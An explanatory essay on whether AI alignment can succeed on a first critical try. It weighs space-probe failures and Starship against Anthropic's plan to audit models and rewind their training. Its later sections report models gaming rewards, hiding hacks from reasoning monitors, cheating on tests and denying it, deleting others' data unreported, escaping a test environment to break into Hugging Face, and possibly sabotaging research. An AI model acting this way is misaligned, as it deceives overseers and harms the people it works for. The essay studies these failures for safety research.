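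Signs of trouble appeared long before the end. The thrusters fired at least ten times as often as the navigators had expected, which multiplied the error. The navigators began using the faulty files in April, and from then on the files did not match the tracking data. Some of the navigators noticed and raised the matter informally, but nobody traced the cause. Their estimate of the closest approach dropped to between 150 and 170 km in the last week, and to about 110 km in the last day. The lowest altitude they thought survivable was about 80 km. The team did not make the one further course correction that the schedule allowed.

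*Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, from JPL, the laboratory that ran the mission, quotes a NASA official who blamed the loss on the agency's failure to detect the error, rather than on the error itself. This is encouraging for people who hope to catch misalignment early, because although the failure allowed no second attempt, for months anyone who followed up the discrepancy could have prevented it. It is also a warning, because the experts had the evidence and still lost the spacecraft to a mistake that a school pupil could understand. The orbiter also had no way to hide its position, whereas an AI that knew its developers were checking it might produce misleading evidence.

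NASA tried to apply the lesson at once. Its *Mars Climate Orbiter Failure Board Releases Report* (1999) lists new measures for the Mars Polar Lander, which was then a few weeks from arrival. They included a new senior manager, daily calls to review technical progress and a detailed analysis of what might go wrong. The lander was also lost, probably because its software registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as touchdown and shut off the engines too soon.

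### Accidents and successes

Chapter 10 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draws on space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security to argue that alignment combines the worst features of all three. In his 2026 post, Yudkowsky explained what some accidents of this kind are meant to prove.

His first case is Viking 1, a lander whose engineers had built it to accept software updates by radio. In 1982 they sent an update to protect the lander's ageing battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. Yudkowsky concludes that a system with a means of correcting errors can still be lost, because an error can destroy that means. Developers who plan to retrain an AI if it misbehaves face the same difficulty if the fault makes the AI resist retraining.

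In 1993, NASA lost contact with the $813 million Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during eleven months in space, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew all the relevant physics and had earlier probes to learn from, but no ground test reproduced those eleven months. Yudkowsky uses this case to argue that experience can help a great deal and still not be enough.

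Reactors of the Chernobyl design had run for years, and there was a written theory of why they wouldn't explode. The one at Chernobyl exploded in 1986 during a safety test. Yudkowsky says the change from normal operation to that test was small compared with the change from today's AIs to one that could kill everybody.

A list of accidents doesn't show how often such projects fail. Viking 1 was NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, and it worked there for six years before the fatal update. All nine NASA orbiters and landers that have reached Mars since the Polar Lander arrived safely. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain more generally that a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ought to be full of evidence and isn't. The safe arrivals don't refute Yudkowsky, though, because NASA had already lost several probes and learned from them.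 People also survived Chernobyl and modified the other reactors of its type.

*Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* cites bridges and the first nuclear test as successes that came without earlier disasters. Engineers don't need to build a bridge a hundred times to know that it will stand, and physicists had satisfied themselves before the test that the bomb wouldn't set fire to the atmosphere. A commenter replied with the book's failed probes, and said that nobody should expect such an ambitious project to succeed by default. The bridges and the nuclear test both relied on a theory good enough to predict the result. Yudkowsky says alignment lacks such a theory, and the essay itself says the biggest worry is that somebody will build AGI before the blueprints are ready.

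The Moon landing, Carlsmith's example of getting something complicated right the first time, relied on staged tests as well as theory. Apollo 8 carried a crew around the Moon in December 1968. Apollo 9 tried out the lunar module in Earth orbit, and Apollo 10 took it to about 15 km above the lunar surface. By the time Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, crews had rehearsed every major part of the flight in space except the last 15 km of the descent and the take-off from the surface. The programme also lost three astronauts to a fire during a ground test in 1967. To copy this approach with AI, developers would need a series of tests that each come close to the dangerous situation without entering it. Studying an AI that can almost take over might be such a test, as long as the AI doesn't behave differently because it knows it can't quite succeed.

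### Starship

SpaceX developed its Starship rocket by launching prototypes it thought might fail. Whitman Cobb (2023), a professor of strategy and security studies, contrasts this with NASA, which spends far longer looking for problems before a launch. NASA's Moon rocket took more than ten years to reach its first flight. SpaceX's approach is faster, but it can cost more because the company has to keep building new rockets.

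The first full Starship blew up in April 2023. Yudkowsky tweeted that someone whose most powerful rocket doesn't reach orbit and land safely on its first flight may be a great head of a rocket company but isn't qualified to run an AGI company. He added that no other human is qualified either. Several readers, including the investor Paul Graham, replied that SpaceX could tolerate failure. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) tried to defend the tweet in *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2*. He argued that Yudkowsky meant that beings able to build a safe superintelligence in a hurry, on the first try, would find rockets so easy that theirs would also work the first time, and that he wasn't criticising SpaceX for testing.

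A commenter on Mowshowitz's post objected that SpaceX hadn't been trying to avoid failure, so the explosion is weak evidence of what people can do when they must. It suggests only that a flawless first flight would have cost more, perhaps 1% or 10% more. If getting AI right the first time added 10% to the cost, that would be manageable, but a tenfold increase would be a hard political problem. Another reader thought that cutting the chance of failure by a factor of ten would take ten times the money and time. By that rule, going from a 90% chance of failure to 0.9% would take a hundred times as much of both. The first commenter doubted that real projects behave like this and asked for examples, but neither had data.

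Mowshowitz also noticed that SpaceX had launched before the proper launch pad was ready, only because nobody wanted to wait. Daily Kos' *SpaceX's giant rocket did much better on its second launch attempt* (2023) reports that the company launched without a water system to protect the pad. SpaceX was hardly racing anyone at the time, but AI companies are racing each other, so each has more reason to skip a precaution that takes months.

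Starship's later record is uneven. The second flight, in November 2023, got much further but also ended in failure. On the fifth, in October 2024, SpaceX caught the returning booster with the launch tower's arms. It then introduced a redesigned upper stage and lost three in a row in early 2025, before the tenth and eleventh flights went largely to plan. Although the physics was well understood, SpaceX found that a new version could fail where the old one had succeeded. It was able to absorb these losses, learn from them and keep flying.

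### Whether a trained model is an attacker

The comparison with security has drawn more criticism than the one with rockets. Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, argued that machine learning is unlike either field. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model and lose little performance, and the model usually still works if they double its size, whereas doubling a rocket's fuel tanks at random would make it explode.

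Pope mainly argues that the training process isn't an adversary. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks on a computer soon blocks almost none, because attackers switch to the 1% that work. But an alignment technique that produces a good AI 99% of the time stays at 99%, because nothing in the training process adapts to get round it. Pope accepts that a misaligned AI would be an adversary once it existed, but says it couldn't go back and sabotage the training that produced it.

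He also questions Yudkowsky's judgment of what works on the first try. Yudkowsky had assumed that generative adversarial networks, a method for training image generators, were too finicky to have worked the first time. According to their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, they worked on the first try, within a day. A LessWrong reader replied that he had heard of others who tried similar ideas and failed, so Goodfellow may just have been unusually good at it.

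Yudkowsky had already conceded part of Pope's main point in 2016, when he said, according to MIRI's transcript, that the code "is not an intelligent adversary if everything goes right". Pope's critics on LessWrong agreed that training is neutral, but said that it is also a search for a program that scores well, and that a program can score well without wanting what its developers want. Coral made the same argument in the 2017 dialogues, that a strong enough search finds flaws whether or not anyone is hostile. The two sides disagree about how often the search produces an AI that works against its developers, which the comparison with security doesn't establish.

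Defenders of the comparison point to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to do things its developer trained it to refuse. Pope answers that these attacks come from users, and that ChatGPT doesn't try to jailbreak itself. He adds that any human, however moral, would behave badly under enough pain or exhaustion, and that good people try to avoid such situations. He thinks giving an AI the same wish to protect its values is far easier than making it immune to every attack.

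That was a better answer in 2023, when chatbots mostly acted only when prompted. The OpenAI models that broke into AISI's simulated network were following instructions, so the break-in doesn't contradict Pope's view of models' goals. But an AI can now carry out the kind of search Yudkowsky worried about, and developers who rely on a safeguard have to consider what would happen if a model directed that search at the safeguard.

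Another complaint is that security culture rewards experts for listing everything that could go wrong. If an expert calls a flaw serious and it turns out not to matter, people forget within three years, but they remember the expert who was right. One critic thinks the same has happened in AI safety. He says that researchers twice tested whether a search process can produce parts with aims of their own, and that the test in which this happened got far more attention than the more realistic one in which the effect disappeared. Somebody replied that the habits of security professionals have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Those habits don't change the danger itself, but people estimate it partly from the examples they have heard, and failed probes and broken ciphers make better stories than ones that worked.

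### The steam engine

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has drawn a scale of how hard it might be to make AI safe. It runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the unsolved mathematical problem of P versus NP, to impossible. His colleague Evan Hubinger uses it to distinguish worlds where making AI safe is easy from worlds where it is hard. Hubinger says that if developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, the problem is about as hard as building the steam engine, or easier. He thinks they could still fail, which would be particularly embarrassing, but he doesn't expect them to.

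A critic replied in January 2026 that the steam engine example is less reassuring than it sounds. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and inventors improved on it for decades. In 1769, after four years of work, Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot produced the first steam-powered vehicle. It had no brakes, which pumps had never needed, and he is said to have driven it into a wall. The critic asks the reader to imagine starting to build that vehicle in 1765, knowing all about pumps and nothing about cars, when any serious mistake would be fatal.

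Olah's scale measures how hard a problem is, not how many tries people get, so failing at a problem near the easy end could still kill everyone. But Cugnot's case doesn't quite fit Hubinger's easy world, where developers can see the faults beforehand, because the need for brakes appeared only once the machine moved. The critic's second argument applies even in that world. A company that knows how to align a superintelligence, but needs time to do it, may skip the work because a competitor is close behind. Even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over, he puts the chance that misaligned AI causes extinction at roughly 10%.

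## Anthropic's plan to align models by trial and error

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) sets out a plan by Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at the company, for the middle of Olah's scale, where aligning AI is neither trivial nor hopeless. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. Bowman wants developers to notice when a model has turned out misaligned and fix it before it does serious harm, because he doesn't expect them to understand alignment well enough to get it right without such corrections. He says the opinions are his own, but that the plan has already motivated major parts of Anthropic's safety research.

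Under Yudkowsky's deep security, developers would remove assumptions until they had an argument for safety they could trust. Bowman largely gives up on such arguments. When he wrote, he thought AI that could automate much of AI research might be only a couple of years away, and he doubted the theory would be ready in time. He predicted that developers' understanding of such systems would look more like today's machine-learning engineering than aerospace engineering, which he found "humbling and disconcerting".

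### Training, auditing and rewinding

Developers begin with a model that has learned to predict text, and fine-tune it (train it further) to be helpful, harmless and honest. At several points they run alignment audits, looking for signs of misalignment by testing the model's behaviour or examining its internals. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, for example by reading the training logs, running the same test on earlier saved versions of the model, or tracing which training data contributed most to the behaviour. Then they rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary, change whatever seems to have gone wrong, and train again.

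Developers repeat this process until the audits find nothing. If they keep failing in the same way, they should change plans and explain as well as they can why alignment looks so hard. They keep monitoring the model once it is in use, and if they see a serious warning sign, they look for the cause again. Otherwise, they could train away the symptom that the audit caught without fixing the underlying fault.

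Bowman's example is Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model from early 2025. Tests on partly trained versions found reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating at a task. Anthropic adjusted the fine-tuning, which partly fixed the problem. In a footnote to Anthropic's essay, Bowman admits that programmers could still find the released model frustrating because it took related shortcuts. Anthropic had judged it worth releasing anyway. That was reasonable for a nuisance, but the plan relies on developers to hold a model back when the remaining fault is dangerous, even if a release is due.

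In a later thread, Bowman described an audit that found a serious fault which had survived fairly substantial safety training. A colleague then noticed that the team had forgotten to include some training data they had prepared. The cause was at least partly a typo in a configuration file. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter to a mistake about as simple, but in this case someone traced the mistake in time.

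### What the plan assumes

Bowman states his assumptions, as Coral's exercise requires. He assumes that ordinary training could plausibly produce a misaligned AGI, since otherwise nobody would need the audits. He also assumes that existing training methods can probably align an early AGI, at least under ideal conditions, since otherwise the loop might never end. He doubts that theory will soon be able to predict whether a particular attempt will work.

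His argument depends mostly on a further assumption, that if an early AGI is misaligned enough to do irreparable harm, some known technique could probably reveal this beforehand. Part of his evidence is an Anthropic trial in which several independent auditing methods uncovered facts about a model that ordinary behavioural tests did not. He adds that he has seen essentially no natural case of misalignment that thorough testing clearly couldn't have caught. But he would not know about a fault that escaped every test and never showed up in use, so the lack of such cases is weaker evidence than it looks.

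Bowman thinks half a dozen well-built checks would be sufficient for any plausible early AGI. To get past them, a model would have to plan something harmful without any hint of it in its written reasoning or in the internal features that people can interpret. It would also have to tell real opportunities from many artificial ones while people routinely reviewed its work. Those requirements are demanding, but Coral would have objected to calling the checks sufficient.

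Anthropic has begun to test its checks. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, a January 2026 post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, describes models trained to sabotage the company openly. A covert saboteur would be a harder test. Bowman wants researchers who know all the checks to build misaligned models that are as likely as possible to pass them. He concedes that if the researchers can't get a model past the checks, that will be only indirect evidence of safety, because they can try only a few of the many ways a model could be misaligned.

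The company has also tried to write down why its existing models are safe to use. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions by those models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. The work took six months and involved hundreds of people. Bowman (2025) writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that it also showed that current models can do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitors them.

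### Whether six checks are better than one

Bowman admits that no single check is reliable enough, so Coral's objection to hiding seven keys on one disk could also be raised against this plan. Suppose each of six checks misses 30% of misaligned models. If the misses are independent, the six together miss about 0.07% (0.3⁶). If every check misses the same models, the six together still miss 30%.

Even a small overlap in what the checks miss can greatly raise their combined miss rate. Suppose 5% of misaligned models can fool all six checks, perhaps because they recognise any test, and the checks fail independently on the rest. If each check still misses 30% overall, the six together miss about 5%, roughly seventy times the rate under full independence, and adding a seventh check of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

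Bowman asks for "largely-independent" defences, and his checks differ more than Amber's hiding places. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test may fool all the behavioural checks at once, but researchers who examine its internals might see that it suspects one. He also names findings that should make developers distrust all the checks, such as a model that misbehaves in a staged situation while an examination of its internals finds nothing wrong. But researchers can't easily measure whether the checks are independent against a capable schemer, because they have only the schemers they caught or built.

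### What repeated audits select for

Bowman acknowledges that repeating the loop creates another problem. Each time developers reject a model and train another, they select slightly for models that pass the audits, and a model can pass because it is aligned or because its misalignment is hard to detect. Repeated auditing is therefore a partial exception to Pope's argument that nothing in training adapts to get around an alignment technique, since developers keep changing the training until a model passes.

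How much this matters depends on how often training produces a misaligned model. Suppose, with invented figures, that the audits pass every aligned model and miss 1% of misaligned ones. If half of 1,000 training runs produce a misaligned model, 500 aligned models and 5 misaligned ones pass, so about 1% of the models that pass are misaligned. If 99% of the runs produce a misaligned model, only 10 aligned models pass, along with about 10 misaligned ones, so about half of the models that pass are misaligned. The table also shows what happens if retraining raises the miss rate to 20%.

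| Training runs that give a misaligned model | Misaligned share of models that pass, if audits miss 1% | The same, if audits miss 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 17% |
| 99% | 50% | 95% |

Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy can therefore see the plan as good protection, while someone who shares Yudkowsky's pessimism expects developers following it to approve a misaligned model about as often as an aligned one, even with excellent audits. Bowman similarly says that the severity of the problem depends on how likely one already believes misalignment to be.

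The number of runs it takes to get a pass gives developers some information about whether the passing model is aligned. If audits miss 1% of misaligned models, developers need about two runs on average when half of runs go wrong, and about fifty when 99% do. So a long series of failures is a reason to distrust the model that finally passes. An early pass is harder to interpret. If 99% of runs go wrong and the audits miss half of the misaligned models, 50.5% of models pass, the same rate as when half of runs go wrong and the audits miss 1%. But when the audits miss half, about 98% of the models that pass are misaligned. Developers can't distinguish these cases by counting passes, so they have to measure the miss rate some other way.

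These calculations treat each run as independent of earlier ones, whereas Bowman expects developers to learn from each failure and make the next run more likely to succeed. He guesses that with excellent versions of all his checks, developers might repeat the process thousands of times without weakening the checks much, but that with only two or three checks and bad luck, a handful of repetitions could be too many. He doesn't derive either figure. He also suggests saving some new checks for late in the process.

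### Cheating and concealment in 2026

Google has since measured how training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as a check on its behavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The model failed to mention 11.2% of its hacks at the start and 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

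A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed about one hack in nine at the beginning and more than one in three at the end, while its own figures would have shown a great apparent improvement. Google found the problem because it also looked at the solutions, the kind of overlap between checks that Bowman recommends. The run was small and separate from any production model, and Google analysed it only afterwards. The penalty also acted directly on the reasoning. Bowman's loop tries to remove the cause of a hack, so it should weaken a check more slowly.

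Cheng also points out that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that outsiders didn't know this at its release because nobody had yet made a benchmark for it. Developers can overestimate how well a check works until someone measures how a model might evade it.

The evidence is more encouraging on reducing bad behaviour once somebody has found it. The security company Gray Swan began publishing its own safety tests in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting it. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%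 of runs and its newer Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8%.

Differences this large suggest that developers can do a lot about cheating, although the figures don't show how. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which also makes it harder for developers to train models to pass them. Even so, a model with a low rate may rarely cheat, or it may recognise the test. Asking a model whether it cheated isn't reliable either. Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, that when AISI tested five leading models on hacking tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it.

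Cheating in a test can also do harm outside it. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a security evaluation. It also mentions Anthropic research in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious kinds of misbehaviour. The break-in was one of Barak's survivable accidents, so OpenAI could learn from it. But Bowman's plan treats testing as the safe part, and an AI able to escape the test and do irreparable harm would make the audit itself a critical try.

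### Handing the problem to AI researchers

Bowman offers the plan only for early AGI, by which he means systems about as capable as human experts in at least some important fields. He expects the plan's main assumptions to weaken once AI is substantially better than people at reasoning. Existing methods may then fail to align it, and it may get past the checks in ways no human tester had imagined. He hopes that by then developers will have trustworthy AI systems to do much of the safety research. The audits have to be good enough to keep a misaligned system from being given that work, because it could sabotage the research or deliberately do it badly.

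Carlsmith defends this approach in an essay on automating alignment research. He wants an AI that safely does this research at least as well as the top human experts, and argues that building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build an aligned superintelligence by themselves, they could build this AI first and then have fast, plentiful help with the remaining work. He also expects that any AI able to escape human control could do research at this level, so he thinks developers will probably have capable AI researchers for at least some time before they lose control.

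Chapter 11 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "An Alchemy, Not a Science", discusses the same hope. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust with it, and that people who don't understand the problem couldn't reliably tell a real solution from a convincing but wrong one.

Their point about danger is less persuasive against Carlsmith's version, which needs many expert-level researchers rather than a single AI that can solve everything. Their point about checking is harder to answer, and Carlsmith partly shares it. He is optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, but worries about conceptual work, since human experts already disagree about which alignment research is good. He would start with the research that people can check and use it to develop better ways of checking the rest. However,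 nobody can safely run the experiment that would show directly whether a method still works on an AI able to take over the world, so the case that it will work has to rest partly on conceptual arguments, which are the hardest to check.

AI researchers would probably also work in teams and build on one another's results. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents, using six leading models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did so. The effect carried over to a new problem with no record of teammates' submissions, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Developers who catch a cheat would therefore have to not only reject it but also keep it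 away from the other agents or replace those that had seen it.

### Slowing down to gain more tries

The plan also needs time. Each rewind may discard part of an expensive training run, and Bowman says developers must be free to take as long as they need to make early AGI demonstrably safe. He adds that it makes sense to investigate doubtful warning signs more deeply if other companies aren't already taking much greater risks. A company in a close race would therefore repeat the process fewer times and investigate fewer of the warning signs it found.

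In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. Another signatory, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, argued in September that the laboratories would soon have to stop scaling at full speed because their methods for aligning and monitoring models weren't good enough yet. The Rundown AI noted that he gave no numerical threshold for a pause and didn't say how long one should last. He wanted outside auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

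A slower pace would give developers time for more rounds of auditing at each level of capability, and could keep the steps between levels small. Developers would still have to move to an AI that could kill everyone, but they could prepare on models only slightly weaker. Carlsmith also wants restraint, because even AIs that can do alignment research safely and well may not have enough time for it. He worries that a long worldwide pause would be hard to achieve, and thinks that if people can manage only a short one, their prospects depend heavily on whether AI can safely do alignment research.

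The Next Web reported that Pachocki expects the pace of progress to depend increasingly on how confident developers are in their monitoring. That confidence would have to be justified. In Google's training run, a monitor that read only the reasoning would have found fewer and fewer hacks while the signs of hacking in the solutions increased. A company that set its pace by such a monitor would have had reason to speed up while the hacking got worse.
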